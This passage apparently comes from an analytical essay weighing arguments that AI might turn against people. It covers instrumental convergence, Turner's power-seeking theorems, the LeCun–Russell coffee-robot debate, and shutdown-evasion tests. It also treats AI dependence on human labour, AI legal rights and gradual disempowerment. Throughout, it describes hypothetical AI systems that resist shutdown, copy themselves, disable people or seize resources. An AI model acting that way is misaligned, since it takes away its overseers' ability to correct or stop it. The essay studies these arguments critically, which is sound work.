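The last step of the inference needs a reason why an AI indifferent to people would come into conflict with them instead of leaving them alone. The usual reason, which also underlies Hinton's argument about sub-goals, is that some things, such as staying in operation, help with almost any goal, and people can interfere with them.

### Instrumental goals

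In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), an early version of this argument, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. This is because advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He uses the example of a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper.

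If someone turns off Omohundro's chess-playing robot, it can't play any more chess. That is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, so it will try to prevent being turned off. More computers would help it play better, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. If someone changed its goal to playing checkers, it would then neglect chess, so it will also protect its goal from changes. Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

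Bostrom later called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and eliminate threats. People could be a threat to it, and they are also made of matter it could use. It might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, then turn on them once it expected to produce more without them.

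Bostrom attached several conditions to this. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. Software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. And gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it.

A modest goal doesn't always remove the problem. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them, using any amount of resources, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. But it would do this only if checking didn't use up anything it cared about, so even a small penalty for using resources would eventually stop it.

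### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its actions take it to other states.

Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to a single end state, or stay on and then choose one of three others, A, B and C. It remains in its end state forever, and only the reward there matters to it. If we know nothing about what it wants, we might draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Being off is best with probability 1/4, so

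$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

With 99 end states to choose from instead of three, the probability would be 99%. Staying on is usually the better choice because it leaves the agent more outcomes to choose from. The agent has no fear of death, and being off is no worse on average than any other single end state.

The theorem does not require random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. If the four rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them, and 18 of these give the 10 to A, B or C. In this sense, staying on is best under "most" reward functions, even if being off is best under the original one. The same holds in Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it best to avoid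 immediate death, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions $R$ it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for $s$, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, being off has a power of 50, the average reward of a single end state. Being on with a choice of A, B and C has a power of 75, the average of the highest of three rewards. "Power" in this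 sense means having good options, and an agent can gain it without making anyone else worse off.

### Why trained systems may differ

The 3/4 result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that staying on leads first to a waiting room, which has its own random reward, and only then to A, B or C. An agent that cares only about its next state ignores A, B and C. It compares the waiting room with being off, and prefers each half the time.

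The result also treats every assignment of rewards as equally likely, but designers choose rewards deliberately. They could fix the reward for being off at 90 and leave the rewards for the other three end states equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Staying on would then be best with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. With 100 other end states, the probability would be above 99.99%, because at least one would almost certainly have a reward above 90. Designers could raise the reward for being off to 100, but then the agent's best option would be to get switched off immediately, which would make it useless.

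The philosopher David Thorstad objects to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has seven states, the probability that staying on is best falls from 3/4 to 3/10. One could accept this result, but then designers could make AI safe simply by offering it enough harmless states. One could instead reply that a sensible AI would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up on predicting behaviour by counting states.

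The number of states depends on how we describe the world, so counting them proves little by itself. The argument works only if the outcomes open to a running AI differ in ways it cares about and the outcomes after shutdown do not. This is true of Omohundro's robot, which can play many games if it is on and none if it is off, no matter how many shutdown states we count. But it is true because of the robot's goal, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a real AI would have a goal like that.

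The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which maximize long-run reward would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why such agents would disempower others. Thorstad stresses that wanting some power, which is common, is far from wanting so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future, as the feared outcome requires. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This comparison is less reassuring for an AI that is indifferent to people, which would lack those scruples.

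Turner has since become more cautious about the theorem. Trained systems are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. A 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the result also holds for non-optimal agents if they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing an agent's goal redirects it to other outcomes just as readily. An agent that picks the best of the four end states 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one at random, still stays on in three quarters of cases. The result doesn't cover an agent that always accepts shutdown, whatever its goal, because that agent is not retargetable.

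Turner welcomed this extension, but in an article on his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading. He also writes that the first paper mistakenly treats reward as what a trained agent aims for. In a later article on TurnTrout, he argues that instrumental convergence always depends on how an AI comes up with plans and chooses between them, as well as on the world. Suppose the best safe plan for curing a disease has an 80% chance of success and a dangerous plan has a 90% chance. The world determines those odds, but whether the AI accepts the lower chance for the sake of safety depends on how it chooses. Turner adds that he is not arguing that advanced AI is safe.

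### Gallow on random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI would have randomly chosen desires, and asks what it would then be likely to do. Gallow first argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own intelligence first, since that would delay the milk.

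Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, an AI with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other. The 3/4 result is consistent with this because Turner's agent can choose among A, B and C after it stays on. If chance picked for it, it would compare the reward for being off with the average of the other three rewards. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, it would then prefer staying on only half the time.

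Gallow does find that an AI making a series of choices is biased towards acts that allow more choices later, towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many situations, towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected. But these are not biases towards survival or gaining resources. Suppose an AI can either end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires will usually favour playing, because that opens up more possible choices. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, since other agents give an AI more decisions to make.

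A bias toward an outcome may not make that outcome likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's argument is effective against the claim that catastrophe follows logically from random desires. But companies want AI that can run a business or a research programme for years, and money and computers are useful for almost any such goal, so some instrumental goals are more likely than they would be with random desires. However, developers also try to give AI goals that include obeying the law and accepting correction. As Gallow says, finding out what desires future systems will have requires empirical work.

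### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

LeCun thinks the worry confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them. AI systems did not evolve this way, they argued, so they need no such instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) argues similarly that we should not expect AI to fear being switched off the way HAL does in *2001*.

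Stuart Russell replied to LeCun in an online exchange reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. The robot would press it without any survival instinct, hatred or wish for power, so the absence of such drives does not make it safe.

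LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that people able to build such a machine would know to include safeguards, just as carmakers include brakes. If a safeguard failed, he said, they could correct the objective or use a second AI designed only to stop the first. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they fight back, so it would seldom be a robot's best plan.

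A small calculation shows how far Russell and Zador really disagree. Suppose people will switch the robot off with probability $q$ if it leaves them alone. If it attacks them, it succeeds with probability $s$, and if it fails they certainly switch it off. Assume too that an attack costs nothing else. The robot then does better by attacking only if

$$s > 1 - q.$$

If $q$ is 5%, an attack is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. In Russell's model the button always works, so $s$ is 1 and the robot presses it however small $q$ is. Russell is right that a motive for attacking people can arise without any drive to dominate. It may be too weak to matter, as Zador rightly says, but this is less reassuring as AI becomes more capable, because $s$ rises. A very capable robot might also protect itself peacefully, for example by putting what Zador called an impenetrable force field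 around its off switch. Russell said he wants to avoid this too, since nobody could then correct the robot.

On safeguards, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximize clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example partly supports both of them. Facebook chose badly but could correct its choice because its software did not resist, whereas the dispute is about systems that might resist correction.

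Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Turner thought the debate was confused, and in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he writes that the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy for an AI, or that an AI learns to seek it, given what we believe about its goals.

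### What AlphaGo Zero would need

AlphaGo Zero surrounds as much territory as it needs to win because the rules of Go reward territory. This can resemble the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, but AlphaGo Zero gains nothing by acting outside the board. Extra computers would make its play stronger, but no legal move would get it any. Omohundro's robot is different because its goal concerns how much chess it plays in the real world, so events away from the board can help or hinder it.

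Before the argument could apply to a program like AlphaGo Zero, the program would need four things:

- **A goal about the world.** Events outside the game would have to affect how well it achieved its goal.
- **Long-range planning.** It would have to look far enough ahead for a later shutdown or a shortage of resources to matter.
- **Knowledge of people.** It would have to know that people could switch it off, or that they held something it could use.
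- **Means to act.** It would need some way to affect people, such as money, access to computers, a robot body or the ability to persuade.

| System | Goal about the world | Plans ahead | Knows about people | Means to act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Within one game | No | None |
| Russell's coffee robot | Yes, until the coffee arrives | Yes | Yes | A button |
| Omohundro's chess robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaking into computers |
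| Language model running a company's email | Depends on its training and instructions | For the length of its task | Yes | Email |

If all four conditions held, an indifferent AI might have a reason to act against people, but it would still have to expect to gain more by doing so than from its alternatives. It might do better by trading with people or staying out of their way, and it would have to account for losing anything they did for it.

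Self-play in a simulated world with scarce resources and long tasks might teach an agent to plan ahead and gather supplies, which more self-play at Go would not. Such an agent might still lack the knowledge of people that a language model starts with.

Tests on language models sometimes supply the conditions that could lead an indifferent AI to act against people. Hinton has described one such test as showing that chatbots "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. A company email then told it that it faced shutdown because the company had dropped that aim, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, Hinton repeated his argument about sub-goals. The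 test fits that argument fairly well because the researchers supplied a goal that shutdown would defeat, but it is poor evidence that a chatbot would want to survive without such a goal.

The argument doesn't depend on how an AI learned its skills. Two robots could play chess equally well even if one was trained on human games and the other by self-play. Suppose both want to win as many games as possible over the next century and have the same knowledge and means to act. Both would lose the same number of games if people switched them off, so they have equally strong reasons to resist. The quantities $q$ and $s$ would also be the same for both. Turner's theorem also has no condition on where an agent's abilities came from.

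Human data could still make a difference earlier, by changing an AI's goals. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Russell had suggested that such a machine might give everyone tumours to test treatments. GPT-4o refused to consider this, on the grounds that its goal was to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad takes this as a sign that advanced AI would not pursue a crudely stated goal without regard for the consequences. The answer shows that the model understood what people would want, but an indifferent AI could understand that too.

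## Whether an AI would need people for its own ends

Even an AI indifferent to people would have a reason to leave them alone if it depended on their work. Hinton's remark that AI might keep people around to run the power stations assumes that this dependence would be temporary.

### When an AI would do better by leaving people alone

A simple inequality describes the choice facing a self-interested AI. It does better by leaving people alone if

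$$C + W + K > R + D.$$

On the left, $C$ is how much the AI cares about people's survival as an end in itself, $W$ is the value of the work they do for it, and $K$ is how difficult it would be to remove them, including the risk that the attempt fails. On the right, $R$ is what the AI could gain from the land, energy and materials that people use, and $D$ is the danger they pose to it, for example because they could switch it off. The numbers in the table are invented.

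| Situation | C | W | K | R | D | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people's work | 0 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 | Leave them alone (70 against 35) |
| Robots do the work, and people are easy to overpower | 0 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1 | Remove them (7 against 26) |
| The same, but the AI cares about people | 20 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1 | Leave them alone (27 against 26) |

Learning without human data bears directly on $C$ at most, because an AI needs the same electricians and faces the same off switch whatever it learned from. If Byrnes is right that human text gives a language model some regard for people, a self-taught AI might start with a lower $C$. This makes no difference in the first row, where the AI leaves people alone even with no care for them, but it can decide the outcome once machines do the work. (Producing training data is also work, so an AI that needs none has slightly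 less use for people. That work doesn't keep the power on, though.)

The terms have to be the AI's own estimates, which could be wrong. An AI trained only in simulated worlds might not know that people run the factories that make its chips, and it could ruin a supply chain it needed.

The inequality also treats people as a single group that an AI would remove either entirely or not at all. An AI that needed electricians would not need everybody, although electricians depend on farmers, doctors and teachers. An AI could also guard its off switch without removing anybody, as in Zador's force field example.

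### What AI depends on people for in 2026

AI needs buildings, chips, electricity and repairs, and people still do much of the work each requires. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate from 1 December 2026 that US construction employment linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 jobs more than the industry's general trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in June. The estimate is rough because it is based on a comparison with a trend, not a count of workers at each site. It equals about 4% of the 8.37 million US construction jobs that Richter (2026), in *Where Are the Jobs?*, reports for October. Spending on data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026).

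Chip factories need far fewer people. Richter describes them as among the most automated of all factories, with a small, highly skilled workforce. But they depend on supplies from elsewhere. Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) reports that the International Energy Agency found a single country dominated the refining of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average market share of 70%. AI chips require some of these minerals.

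In November 2026 the IEA reported that delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment were limiting how fast the industry could grow. It expected the shortages to last for years (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, in the Italian magazine Panorama, reports that a data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or a substation takes about twice as long. Power transformers used to arrive within 6 to 12 months and now take 24 to 48 months. Some finished data centres have no power because they are still waiting for a grid connection.

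An AI that got rid of people in 2026 would therefore lose the workers who run the grid and who make and install spare parts. But this dependence may not protect people for long, because the same shortages make it profitable to automate the work.

Robots have so far reduced AI's dependence on people unevenly. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people are still far better than AI at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry. Their evidence about laundry dates from 2022 and January 2024, which is old for this field. Hiring is a better guide, and builders of data centres and factories were short of electricians in the autumn of 2026, even though they would have been eager to buy robots that could wire a building. Machines can do much more in chip factories, where the surroundings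 are controlled and the work repeats. Salib and Goldstein don't expect people's general lead in physical work to last very long, though they think human hands might stay better at some delicate tasks.

### Why a better worker may still hire a worse one

People could be useful to an AI even if it were better than them at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 10 units of maintenance, while a person can produce 1 unit of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of maintenance it produces, while the person gives up only 1. Economists would therefore say that the person has a comparative advantage in maintenance.

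Both sides gain if people receive between 1 and 10 units of research for each unit of maintenance. Suppose the rate is 5 and the AI needs 10 units of maintenance. If it does the work itself, it spends an hour and produces no research. If it gives people 50 units of research to do the work, it can spend that hour producing 100 units and keep 50. The people work for ten hours and receive 50 units, whereas they could have produced only 10 in that time.

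A smarter AI might have even more reason to hire people. If it could produce 1,000 units of research an hour but still only 10 units of maintenance, it would give up 100 units of research for each unit of maintenance it did. Salib and Goldstein make this point about a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own server racks, but that would take time away from finding primes, so it might hire a person to do it and offer the formula for a vaccine as payment.

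### When taking pays more than trading

The argument from trade holds only if people get to keep what they have. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts the theory of comparative advantage but denies that it would protect people from a much more powerful AI. Like Byrnes, he gives the example of the Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily more profitable to Europeans than their land.

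The example of research and maintenance shows that an AI can gain more by taking a person's resources than by trading with them. An hour of the person's maintenance work saves the AI a tenth of an hour, in which it can produce 10 units of research. That is the most it can gain from the person's hour, even if it gives them nothing in return. Suppose the land and energy that support the person for an hour would let the AI run for an extra fifth of an hour. By taking them, it would gain 20 units of research. Leaving aside what the AI would lose by taking these resources, trade protects the person only if the resources would give the AI less than an extra tenth of an hour. Making the AI ten times better at research but no better at maintenance doesn't help the person, because the gain from trading rises to 100 units and the gain from taking rises to 200.

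Yudkowsky was replying to people who expect AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that used the rest would lose almost nothing by sparing it. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. The AI's total wealth likewise appears on neither side of the inequality. Yudkowsky's argument also implies that if the Earth's share of the light was worth so little to the AI, a little care would be enough. He grants that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so while giving up very little, but he doesn't think developers know how to make an AI want this.

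Yudkowsky explains why an AI would want all the sunlight by arguing that companies will keep replacing less persistent systems with more persistent ones, which solve harder problems and earn more. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into software that, by mistake, was not running. The model found a way to start the software and make it output the answer. The test shows persistence at an assigned task, which is far from wanting unlimited resources.

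Trade can also fail because a machine replaces the person. Yudkowsky writes that to get $77 from Arnault for a cookie, he must both want one and be unable to buy it more cheaply elsewhere. Suppose a simple robot can do 1 unit of maintenance an hour, and the AI gives up only half a unit of research to use it. The AI would then give a person no more than half a unit of research for the same maintenance, and the person would do better by producing research alone, at 1 unit an hour. The person still has work to do, but nothing guarantees that it will pay for food and housing. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and points out that there are far fewer horses than there used to be.

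Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that human work would keep its value, and later discussed the comparison with horses in *What About The Horses?* (2025). The discussion under the first essay sets out three differences. Engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI may not be a perfect substitute for people. People, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. People also own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. The first two are good reasons to expect human work to keep some value for longer than horses' work did. The third assumes that people remain in control of AI, so it doesn't address the fear that they will lose control.

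### Whether legal rights could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose making trade more attractive than conflict by giving AI systems some of the rights corporations have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They consider an AI with roughly human abilities and goals that differ from its owner's. Under present law, its owner may shut it down or retrain it at any time. Threatening such an AI with punishment would do little, since it already expects to lose everything.

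They describe the resulting conflict with invented payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever people do, the AI gets more by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they leave it alone, and 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

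A promise not to fight would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off would not reliably help either, because it would make the AI better off only by making people worse off. People would therefore be tempted to withdraw it, and the AI would expect them to.

Trade is different because it benefits both sides, and courts can enforce a small contract. If each exchange gives each side 3 units, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. War also destroys resources. If it would destroy 20% of them and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% of the original total, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. But the terms of peace could be harsh. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, people could expect only 4%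 from a war, and might have to accept a deal that gave them little more.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. However, an AI might be able to replace its trading partners with copies of itself, which none of these people could do.

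The argument has several weak points, some of which its authors discuss openly:

- **The future may count for less.** Salib and Goldstein say that if later exchanges counted for less than earlier ones, it would generally just take more exchanges for peace to win. This is wrong if the discount is large enough. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only $3/0.001 = 3{,}000$, which is less than 5,000. A 0.1% chance at each exchange that a machine takes over the people's work would have the same effect. Larger gains from each exchange would restore the argument.
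- **The AI could trade first and attack later.** In their model, an AI that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however long it has been trading. A real AI could keep its earlier profits and attack once it expected little from further trade.
- **People may use what the AI lacks.** If the AI is short of chips, it can hire people cheaply, because nobody eats chips. If it is short of energy, people compete with it, and it would do best to take the power and "let humans starve in the dark".
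- **Both sides have to trust each other.** Even when trade pays best, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Legal rights could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.
- **A very powerful AI would not need the deal.** If it could defeat people at almost no cost, or had no use for their work, rights would make no difference.

The IEA reports shortages in the supply chains for both chips and energy, so its findings don't settle which will be the main limit. According to Panorama, though, electricity is harder to deliver than to generate. A shortage of transformers and power lines puts AI in less direct conflict with people's survival than a shortage of energy would, and people are still needed to build this equipment.

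Rights could also help an AI grow rich enough to be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant these rights only if the AI did not use its wealth to become better able to harm people, and would deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its affairs private. They think rights would still reduce the danger more often than they increased it. That depends on whether people could enforce those limits on an AI whose abilities were growing.

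### How people could become unnecessary without any AI deciding it

People could lose their economic importance even if no AI ever assessed their value. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on them. People can vote, strike or boycott, but employers also need workers, businesses need customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

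If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Managers who replace workers may only be trying to keep their companies from failing. Young people then have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes employers turn to AI sooner. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens productive or to listen to them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed the change.

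Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but have much less influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 60 to 100, but they now direct only a tenth of all spending. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities. If AI businesses bid up the prices of land, food and energy fivefold, that income of 100 will buy only as much of these as 20 did before.

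This scenario could happen even with aligned language models that learned from human text and do exactly what their owners ask. An AI's care for people would not be enough to prevent it, because an AI that cared about a dismissed worker might still do the worker's job if its owner told it to.

The US labour market shows little sign of such a decline so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and unemployment was 4% in November. IBTimes UK warns against subtracting these layoffs from the 319,000 construction jobs, because the figures cover different periods and the layoff count excludes jobs that companies stopped filling. The construction jobs may also disappear once the data centres are finished. But low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute a prediction about what will happen when AI can do most people's work.

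The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. Their feedback loops all make the problem worse, and they leave out loops that would slow it down, such as protest movements that grow as more people lose their jobs. Jedlička argues that inventors may make a change possible, but people decide whether to adopt it. Jedlička also thinks the greatest disruption might come from conflict over advanced AI before it arrives.

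The criticism is persuasive against any claim that the decline is inevitable, but it is less fair to the original paper, which does ask whether people would notice and organize. Kulveit and colleagues answer that such efforts might fail, because the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other. Resistance has succeeded many times in history, but the people who resisted usually did work that somebody needed. In 2026, electricians could halt construction of a data centre by striking, but they would lose that power once robots could do the wiring.
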